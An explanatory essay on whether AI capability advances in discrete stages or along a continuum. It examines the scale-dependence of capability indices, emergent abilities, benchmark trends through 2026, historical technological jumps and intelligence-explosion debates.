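### Order without distances

Lewis's more basic objection is that the index can show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them comes from an assumption. That objection would hold even if each model were equally capable in every area.

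Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. In Lewis's example of 88 and 27 percent, the distance of three units comes from the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues chose that curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and Lewis notes that it fitted the data equally well, explaining 86.8 percent of the variation against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve.

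The choice of scale can change whether progress looks steady, slowing or accelerating. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50, 73 and 88 percent on one benchmark. The table gives their capability on three scales. The first is the logistic scale of the index, with α at 1. The second is the percentage, which a straight line would use. The third is the odds of a right answer, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones.

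| | Logistic scale | Percentage | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Second model | 1 | 73 | 2.7 |
| Third model | 2 | 88 | 7.3 |
| Gain in the first year | 1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Gain in the second year | 1 | 15 | 4.6 |
| Progress is | steady | slowing down | speeding up |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, and the scores don't show which spacing is right. Researchers can avoid choosing a curve by letting each benchmark's curve take its own shape. But then, as Lewis explains, the data determine capability only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning that any change of scale that keeps the order fits the data equally well.

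*Humanity's First Exam* reports that, on the same questions, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers have to be right.

Lewis adds that a test score is only a proxy for the ability people care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, nobody concludes that the first is 50 percent better at mathematics. The value of an extra point also depends on the work. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of accuracy, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it usually failed.

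The objection has limits, some of which Lewis concedes. A different curve would change the index's details much more than its overall pattern. People can also roughly compare some gaps without a formula. Lewis's example is that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, few people would doubt that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 is larger than that between two versions of GPT-5 released a few months apart.

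### Jumps and rates

Despite this objection, whether capability ever truly jumps doesn't depend on the scale, so that part of the dispute between the stage and continuum views remains. Suppose capability is 2 until noon one day and 5 from noon onwards, without passing through the values in between. Any continuous new scale that keeps the order will give those two levels different numbers, so the jump will remain. A curve without a jump will likewise have none on the new scale.

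Whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale used to measure capability. If C is capability over time and f(C) is the same capability on a new scale, the acceleration on the new scale is f″(C) × (C′)² + f′(C) × C″. The second term has the same sign as the original acceleration, but the first depends on the curvature of f and can outweigh the second. The same models can therefore be accurately described as "improving exponentially" on one scale and "hitting a wall" on another.

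A true jump is hard to find in the record because companies release models one at a time, so every chart of released models consists of steps. Researchers therefore look for steps much larger than the earlier trend would have produced, but what counts as "much larger" depends on the scale. Suppose four successive models score 98, 98.5, 99 and 99.9 percent. In percentage points, the last gain is less than twice the one before. On the logistic scale, it is more than five times as large. Two researchers could disagree about whether the last model was a discontinuity without either making an error.

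Choosing the scale before looking at the data would at least stop people from picking the one that suits their view. Another option is to use quantities that already have units, such as dollars or hours of work. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because they are closest to what people care about.

### Prediction as a test

A defender of the index can answer that a scale is justified if it is useful, and that a useful scale predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model can complete half the time. They fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of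 62 percent for single benchmarks.

Zhu ran a stricter test on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step jobs with software tools. Zhu hid each one in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Release date and model size explained 46 percent of the variation, so part of any index's predictive success comes from newer models being better. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent. Three separate factors explained 81 percent, but their advantage over the average disappeared under some statistical methods. For these benchmarks at least, a single number explains most of the variation that several would.

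This is good evidence for a common dimension, but three of the eleven predictors were imitations of paid work, and Zhu leaves open whether any of the scores predict how a model performs in an actual job.

Successful prediction also does little to answer Lewis's objection about distances. Someone could replace every number in the index with its square or its exponential, adjust the prediction formula to match, and predict the same results equally well. The choice of scale matters once a forecaster extends a trend past the data. Suppose three models that scored 50, 73 and 88 percent saved a firm $1 million, $2 million and $3 million a year, and the next model scores 95 percent. Extending a straight line through the last two points gives annual savings of about $4 million on the logistic scale and about $5.5 million on the odds scale.

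## Do abilities appear suddenly or build up gradually?

An index that averages many tests can rise smoothly even if each skill appears all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Size means either the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the amount of computation used to train it.

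One example from Wei and colleagues is an arithmetic test with problems such as adding two three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost nothing right, but performance jumped at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters, so the threshold differed between model families. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. If they were right, further scaling might bring new abilities without warning, much as the stage view suggests.

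### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. If it gets each token right with probability p, the answer needs L tokens, and errors are independent, then the chance of a fully correct answer is about p^L. For an answer that needs ten correct steps, this gives:

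| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50 to 80 percent adds only 11 percentage points to the score for complete answers, while the smaller rise from 80 to 99 percent adds 79. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with 50 percent accuracy per step gets about one answer in a thousand completely right and will probably score zero on 100 questions.

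Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the right-or-wrong marking but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

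Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, and on six of their tasks they found that models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed close to random. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks a category and doesn't have to get a long chain of steps right.

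### When only a complete answer has value

The scoring critique explains the steep curve, but the curve can still matter. Suppose a firm wants software to copy ten-digit account numbers from invoices. If one digit is wrong, the payment goes to the wrong account or fails, so the firm cares about the right-hand column of the table. For this firm, going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy per digit turns a useless tool into one that might be worth having. A translator who receives a draft with one bad sentence in ten, however, still saves work by using the other nine. The right scoring rule therefore depends on what someone can do with a partly correct answer.

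The critique does show that the jump need not be a surprise. A forecaster who has seen only the scores of 0.1 and 11 percent has little reason to expect 90, but one who has measured accuracy on single steps can raise it to the tenth power and anticipate the steep rise. The calculation is rough because errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that catches its own mistakes will score higher than the calculation predicts.

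Many tasks don't divide neatly into steps, but researchers can also test for partial ability in a model that scores near zero by giving it hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave weak models varying amounts of help with each problem, such as part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that could solve almost nothing alone. The researchers then fitted one curve to model size and help together, and used it to estimate what a larger model would score with no help.

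One trial used school-level maths problems and models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the model's actual score of 25.9 percent. The standard method, fitted to the same small models without hints, was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The hints require either a correct solution to each problem or a stronger model, so the method is hard to apply to things that nobody can do yet.

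### Thresholds in the loss

Some bends in the performance curve remain even when tests give partial credit. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation, so plotting abilities against loss is a natural way to see when they appear.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same body of text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two sets of maths problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. The threshold was the same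 for models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The threshold remained on the exams when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Another continuous measure did improve earlier, but they doubt that this reflected real progress on the task.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found the same pattern in much simpler models. In its experiments, larger models gained new abilities after fewer training examples, but models of every size gained a given ability at about the same loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), another 2025 study found that the link between loss and ability also holds across different model designs, as long as the training data stays the same.

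A forecaster who knows a model's future loss still has to know where performance on a task will change abruptly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, went up and down, or rose suddenly. The pattern could also change with details of the test. Scores on one set of common-sense questions followed an erratic curve in one study and a smooth curve in another, but the studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. A smooth fall in loss is therefore poor evidence that any particular skill will improve smoothly.

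### The luck of the training run

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one model at each size, because training a large model many times costs too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could do this and the rest mostly couldn't, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

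Suppose the chance that a trained model has some ability is 10, 40, 70 and 100 percent at four successive sizes. A company that trains one model at each size will see failures and then, at some point, a success, and it may conclude that the ability first becomes possible at that size. Another company using different random seeds may see the same jump one size earlier. The average success rate across a hundred companies would rise steadily with size.

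Zhao and colleagues also found that models below a certain depth or width never succeeded, whatever the seed. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so the visible jump in performance overstated it. In a second experiment, they reset the last layer of a real language model 80 times and retrained it on news articles and exam questions. The retrained models again fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. Part of the apparent new ability to pass exams was therefore the ability to answer in the right format.

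Abrupt changes also happen within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random seeds for each size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, a model assigned almost no probability to the right answer for thousands of steps, then jumped to a high probability between one saved version and the next. When the jump came varied with the seed, though it came earlier on average in larger models.

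Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had found that attention in small models improves while the score is still flat. So even this kind of jump follows gradual changes inside the model.

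In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs on particular skills that did not show in the smooth total. Similarly, a town's electricity use can fall smoothly for years even though each household changes its light bulbs in an afternoon. A single narrow skill can therefore advance in stages while the average of thousands advances continuously. However, the experiments that repeat training many times use small models and simple skills, so nobody knows how far the pattern carries over to something as broad as managing a project.

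### A missing ingredient

Some people hold the stage view because they think generality requires something that narrow systems lack entirely, so giving those systems more of what they already have will never produce it. This argument has little to do with test curves.

Computers provide the best precedent for a sudden jump in ability. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A simple pocket calculator is not such a machine, and extra buttons for square roots or percentages won't make it one. But with a few additional parts that let it store a program, write to an expandable memory and use one result to select the next instruction, it can compute anything computable. If thinking has a similar threshold, AI could look narrow until it crosses it.

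The analogy has two weaknesses. First, today's AI already runs on universal computers, so the missing ingredient must be something other than universality, and the argument has no definition of it as exact as Turing's. Second, universality concerns what a machine can do with unlimited time and memory. With enough of both, a computer of the 1950s could have edited a feature film. In practice, computers took over payrolls decades before they took over film editing, because editing required speed and memory that were not yet cheap. Some effects took half a century to arrive, even though the threshold was perfectly sharp in principle.

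A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is organized in much the same way, yet only humans have built cities or developed vaccines. One possible explanation is that humans gained a distinct new ability, usually thought to be language. Another is that a moderately larger brain was enough by itself. Both explanations suggest that AI might quickly go from being roughly as useful as a chimpanzee to being as useful as a person.

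But much of the gap between the species arose long after the human brain did. People with brains like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and a person who grew up alone would not invent vaccines. Suppose each generation discovers ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of what it knows. If the share is 50 percent, the stock of techniques settles at 20. At 90 percent it settles at 100, and at 99 percent at 1,000. Slightly better teaching can therefore make a large difference without any new ingredient, although getting close to 1,000 takes hundreds of generations.

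The leap from chimpanzee to human is weak evidence about the next step in AI. AI developers can train a model from the start on much of what people have written down, whereas early humans had no such record to learn from. AI companies also select for useful work in every model they build, but natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for their engineering, so chimpanzees were not an early stage in a progression towards technology.

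### Learning from experience

Learning from experience is the easiest of the proposed ingredients to test. A new employee improves over the first month, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. Anything the model learns on the job has to fit into the current conversation or its notes. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which reflects this weakness.

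ARC-AGI-3 tests a short form of such learning. Its puzzle games come without instructions, and players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI reports 7.8 percent for its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then scored 62.7 percent, and calls this "a noticeable step-function change".

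Whether Astra's gain was a step depends on the scale, as it did with the capabilities index. In percentage points, Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was more than seven times Sol's gain over GPT-5.5. On the logistic scale, the two gains were nearly equal, at about 3 units each.

Astra's 62.7 percent came from the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up that kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At the same maximum level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6 percent there, and its best score in that set-up was 99.9 percent. OpenAI found that the same two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

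Memory had a large effect here, and one could call it the missing ingredient. But turning on the two settings improved models that could already play some of the games, and OpenAI's own products already used both. Someone who saw only the standard results might have mistaken a limit of the set-up for a limit of the model.

ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. But when Astra retained its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, so the sudden improvement comes when they reach that understanding. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and remembering one's reasoning within a game is much easier than learning a trade.

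EBR-bench, used in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), requires learning over a longer period. Models played the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted toward their score. An experienced human player had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. The models scored far lower and did not improve with practice. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the available decks. With a strategy guide written by an experienced player, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. In July 2026 this looked like good evidence that the models lacked a necessary ability.

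Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning more directly, as the difference between a model's best score after eight practice games and its best score with no practice. In July the difference was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. In October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The models' parameters did not change during play, so the improvement had to come through notes and summaries. The size of the gain is uncertain because Epoch AI revised its methods several times between July and October, and outside auditors thought the design held the models back. Even so, a gain of two to five objectives out of 21 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system either learns from experience or doesn't.

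The total scores moved much more abruptly. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had played the card without discovering its full use, and the best human player in Epoch AI's trials had relied on it too. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. For a business, the trick might have been the valuable part, since a firm that finds a much cheaper way to do a job can keep using it.

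## Has AI progress been steady, or has it jumped?

Individual skills can appear abruptly while the average across skills improves smoothly, so researchers have to measure the overall pace of AI progress separately. On most measures, progress sped up around September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The initial jump was equal to less than a year of earlier progress. The change in speed mattered more, because the best models have improved about twice as fast since then.

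### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives the example of the world's tallest structures, whose record height took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Around 2650 BC the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall. Reaching that height would have taken about another 43,000 years if the record had kept rising by the same number of metres per century, or about 11,500 if it had kept rising by the same percentage. The jump was huge either way, but its size in years depends heavily on which trend is assumed.

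Whether an advance counts as a large jump can depend on the trend line used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

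### How often other technologies jumped

Grace's survey covers 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too messy to support firm conclusions about them. Nuclear weapons were one of the ten largest jumps. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

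These counts probably overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2015) chose trends that seemed likely to contain large discontinuities, and describes the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A single trend can also contain several jumps, so the chance that a given technology will jump is not ten in 37.

Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though aeroplanes' speed and range had both improved gradually. Grace thinks people who followed trends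 in rocketry could have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missiles flew.

Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on the measure. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while ships took over a week. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, ships were still faster.

Progress after the jumps also varied. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, so that jump did not begin a period of faster growth. By contrast, a ceramic that set a record temperature for superconductivity in 1987 was part of a burst of discoveries that kept raising the record. Grace suspects that a change in the rate of progress is often the more basic event, and that the jump is only its beginning. AI progress since 2024 fits this pattern better than it fits the *Great Eastern*'s.

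### AI progress in hours of work

METR's time horizon measures progress in hours of human work, which makes it easier to interpret than an index. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

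Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is two hours, but its 80 percent horizon on the same curve is only about 25 minutes. A firm that needs reliable work would therefore get much less from the model than the two-hour figure suggests.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

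GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Reaching GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 took about twelve doublings, or one every six or seven months. When METR compared trend lines for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so progress had been steady on that scale. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, argues that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, which would mean doubling about every three and a half months. It leaves open whether the faster pace is temporary.

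METR's tests are becoming too easy to show whether progress is steady or jumps. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, but few of the tasks were too hard for the newest models. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task, the results cannot show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60. METR could therefore miss a jump at that level, or mistake a few lucky successes for one.

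A horizon of eight hours also wouldn't mean AI can do a day of anybody's job. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results a computer can check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

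### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most direct test for a change of pace. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another was a line that could bend at a single date if that fit the data better, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upward by different amounts, from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola.

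A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on later models. For the capabilities index, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in their predictions for the next six months. They then added one more model and repeated the process. The main conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from making progress look faster than it is.

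Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so this result supports the stage view less than it first appears to. The evidence that progress sped up is much clearer than the evidence for a sudden break. Testing on later data also doesn't protect against hindsight, because researchers already knew by 2026 that reasoning models had done unusually well and so had a good reason to fit a separate line to them.

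Even the date of the change is uncertain. In an earlier analysis that allowed one break, Epoch AI found that progress on the capabilities index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. It found a 40 percent speed-up in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months in simulated data, but their simulations had a single abrupt change in speed, whereas real progress may change pace more gradually.

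### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI repeated the analysis of its index with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that conversion rate, the horizon would double about every ten months at the non-reasoning models' pace and about every four months at the reasoning models' pace.

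The two lines also give the size of the jump in years. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models began at 137.3. The line for non-reasoning models stood at about 132.6 and was rising by 6.4 points a year. The gap of 4.7 points was equal to about nine months of progress at that rate. That is far less than the ten years Grace requires for even a moderate discontinuity, although that threshold may be too high for a field whose trend line begins only in March 2023.

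The estimate is rough because individual models scatter widely around both lines. Non-reasoning models also closed the initial gap fairly soon. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini's score in February 2025, less than six months after o1-mini came out, though newer reasoning models were well ahead by then.

The difference in slope had a larger effect over time. If the old trend had continued, the best model would have scored about 144 in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, nearly three years ahead of the old trend. Most of that lead built up gradually after September 2024.

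A larger jump may have come just before the trend line begins. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap nearly three times as large as the one in September 2024. GPT-4 also led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while no later model up to July 2026 had led for much longer than three months. But the updated analysis starts with GPT-4, so it has no earlier trend for converting the gap into years.

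### Was it a new stage?

Reasoning models are a plausible candidate for a new stage, because they changed both the level of capability and the speed of progress. But it is hard to say what the stage would consist of. Epoch AI notes that several changes arrived within a few months. Developers let models use more computation while answering, trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), and had them write out their reasoning. A company can increase any of these by degrees without increasing the others.

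The speed-up may also be narrower than the term "stage" suggests. The three measures that accelerated rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This makes it easy to reward a model for correct answers, and AI companies have worked to improve these skills. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible.

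WeirdML is a partial test of this idea. It involves programming, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If the new methods had raised every ability equally, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. Its scores showed no detectable acceleration, but they cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real one could have been missed.

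This evidence best fits a change in training methods that made progress faster, at least in some important fields. It doesn't show that AI crossed a border between narrow AI and AGI in September 2024. The change is compatible with capability advancing along a continuum, though not at a constant speed.

The exact ratio of 14 to 6 depends on the index's scale. METR's time horizon also accelerated, but Epoch AI measured that acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Measured in hours, the horizon had been speeding up since long before 2024, because steady doubling adds more hours each year.

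### The trend in late 2026

The faster trend continued into the autumn. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. This is almost exactly the 165.3 given by extending the trend for reasoning models to Astra's release on 3 September, even though OpenAI's president thought the model might be AGI. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

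Small differences between these scores mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds results. Fable 5.1, for example, scored 164 overall in Lee's comparison and 166 in October. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A rising trend predicts new records, so a model can rank first without being above the trend. The trend line reaches about 168 in mid-November, and Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a new leading model runs from about 164 to 174. A score of 170 would be ordinary progress, while one well above 174 would be a reason to look for another break in the trend.

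Progress on a single test can look like a sudden jump even when the overall index stays close to its trend. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the hardest tier of this mathematics benchmark. As recently as early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent, though the two scores may not be strictly comparable because Epoch AI has revised the test. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the best score on the overall index rose from about 155 to 162, which was close to the trend.

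### How long AI takes to pass people

Steady progress can also look like a step if AI moves quickly through the range of human ability. AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long AI took to cross that range in several fields, and Mantell and Stewart give a recent example from the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*.

| Field | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 50 years |
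| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| *Slay the Spire* | Struggling to win | Over 90% wins at base difficulty | 6 months |

Chess illustrates how steady progress can look like a jump if it is fast enough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 on the Elo rating scale and the highest recorded human rating at 2,882. Chess programs took 49 years to cross that range, gaining an average of a little over 40 points a year. A program that gained a constant 4,000 points a year would cross it in about six months. Someone who played against it once a year might win easily one year and have no chance the next.

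According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), image classification software took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to reach that of a trained one. People who noticed the software only once it could compete with them would have missed most of its progress.

The table doesn't prove that crossings are getting faster. Its rows cover different portions of the human range, and winning *Slay the Spire* at base difficulty is not the same as beating the best players. The rows also have different starting points, since chess programmers began with the slow computers of the mid-twentieth century, whereas the models that learned to win at *Slay the Spire* already had years of general training. The table also omits fields where AI has improved for decades without catching up with people.

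Whole jobs may be among those slower cases. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In the examples from games and images, AI took anywhere from six months to half a century to go from a beginner's level to an expert's, so these examples are little help in predicting how long it will take to go from a poor employee to an excellent one.

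## Could AI that improves AI cause a sudden break?

The trends so far come from years when people did most of the research that improves AI, so those trends could be a poor guide to what happens once AI does that research itself. I. J. Good described this situation as an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one.

Good's argument shows why improvement might continue without people, but not why it would speed up. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor designs one that is 5 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines improve forever, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. For an explosion, each improvement has to speed up research by more than the added difficulty of finding the next one slows it down.

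### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, have long disagreed about what an intelligence explosion would look like from outside. Yudkowsky expects a sharp break, in which AI might have only modest effects on the economy until some system becomes good enough at improving itself, then pass human ability in months or less. Yudkowsky has compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. As long as each generation of neutrons produced a slightly smaller one, the reaction died out. The final layers were much like the earlier ones, but with them in place each generation was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

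Christiano replies that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be valuable, so companies would pay for it and economic growth would rise. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* turns this into a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

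The essay called this a "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the growth would be fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year, and at that rate it takes more than twenty years to double. By "continuous", the essay meant that weaker versions of a powerful AI would visibly change the economy first, which could still leave little time to prepare.

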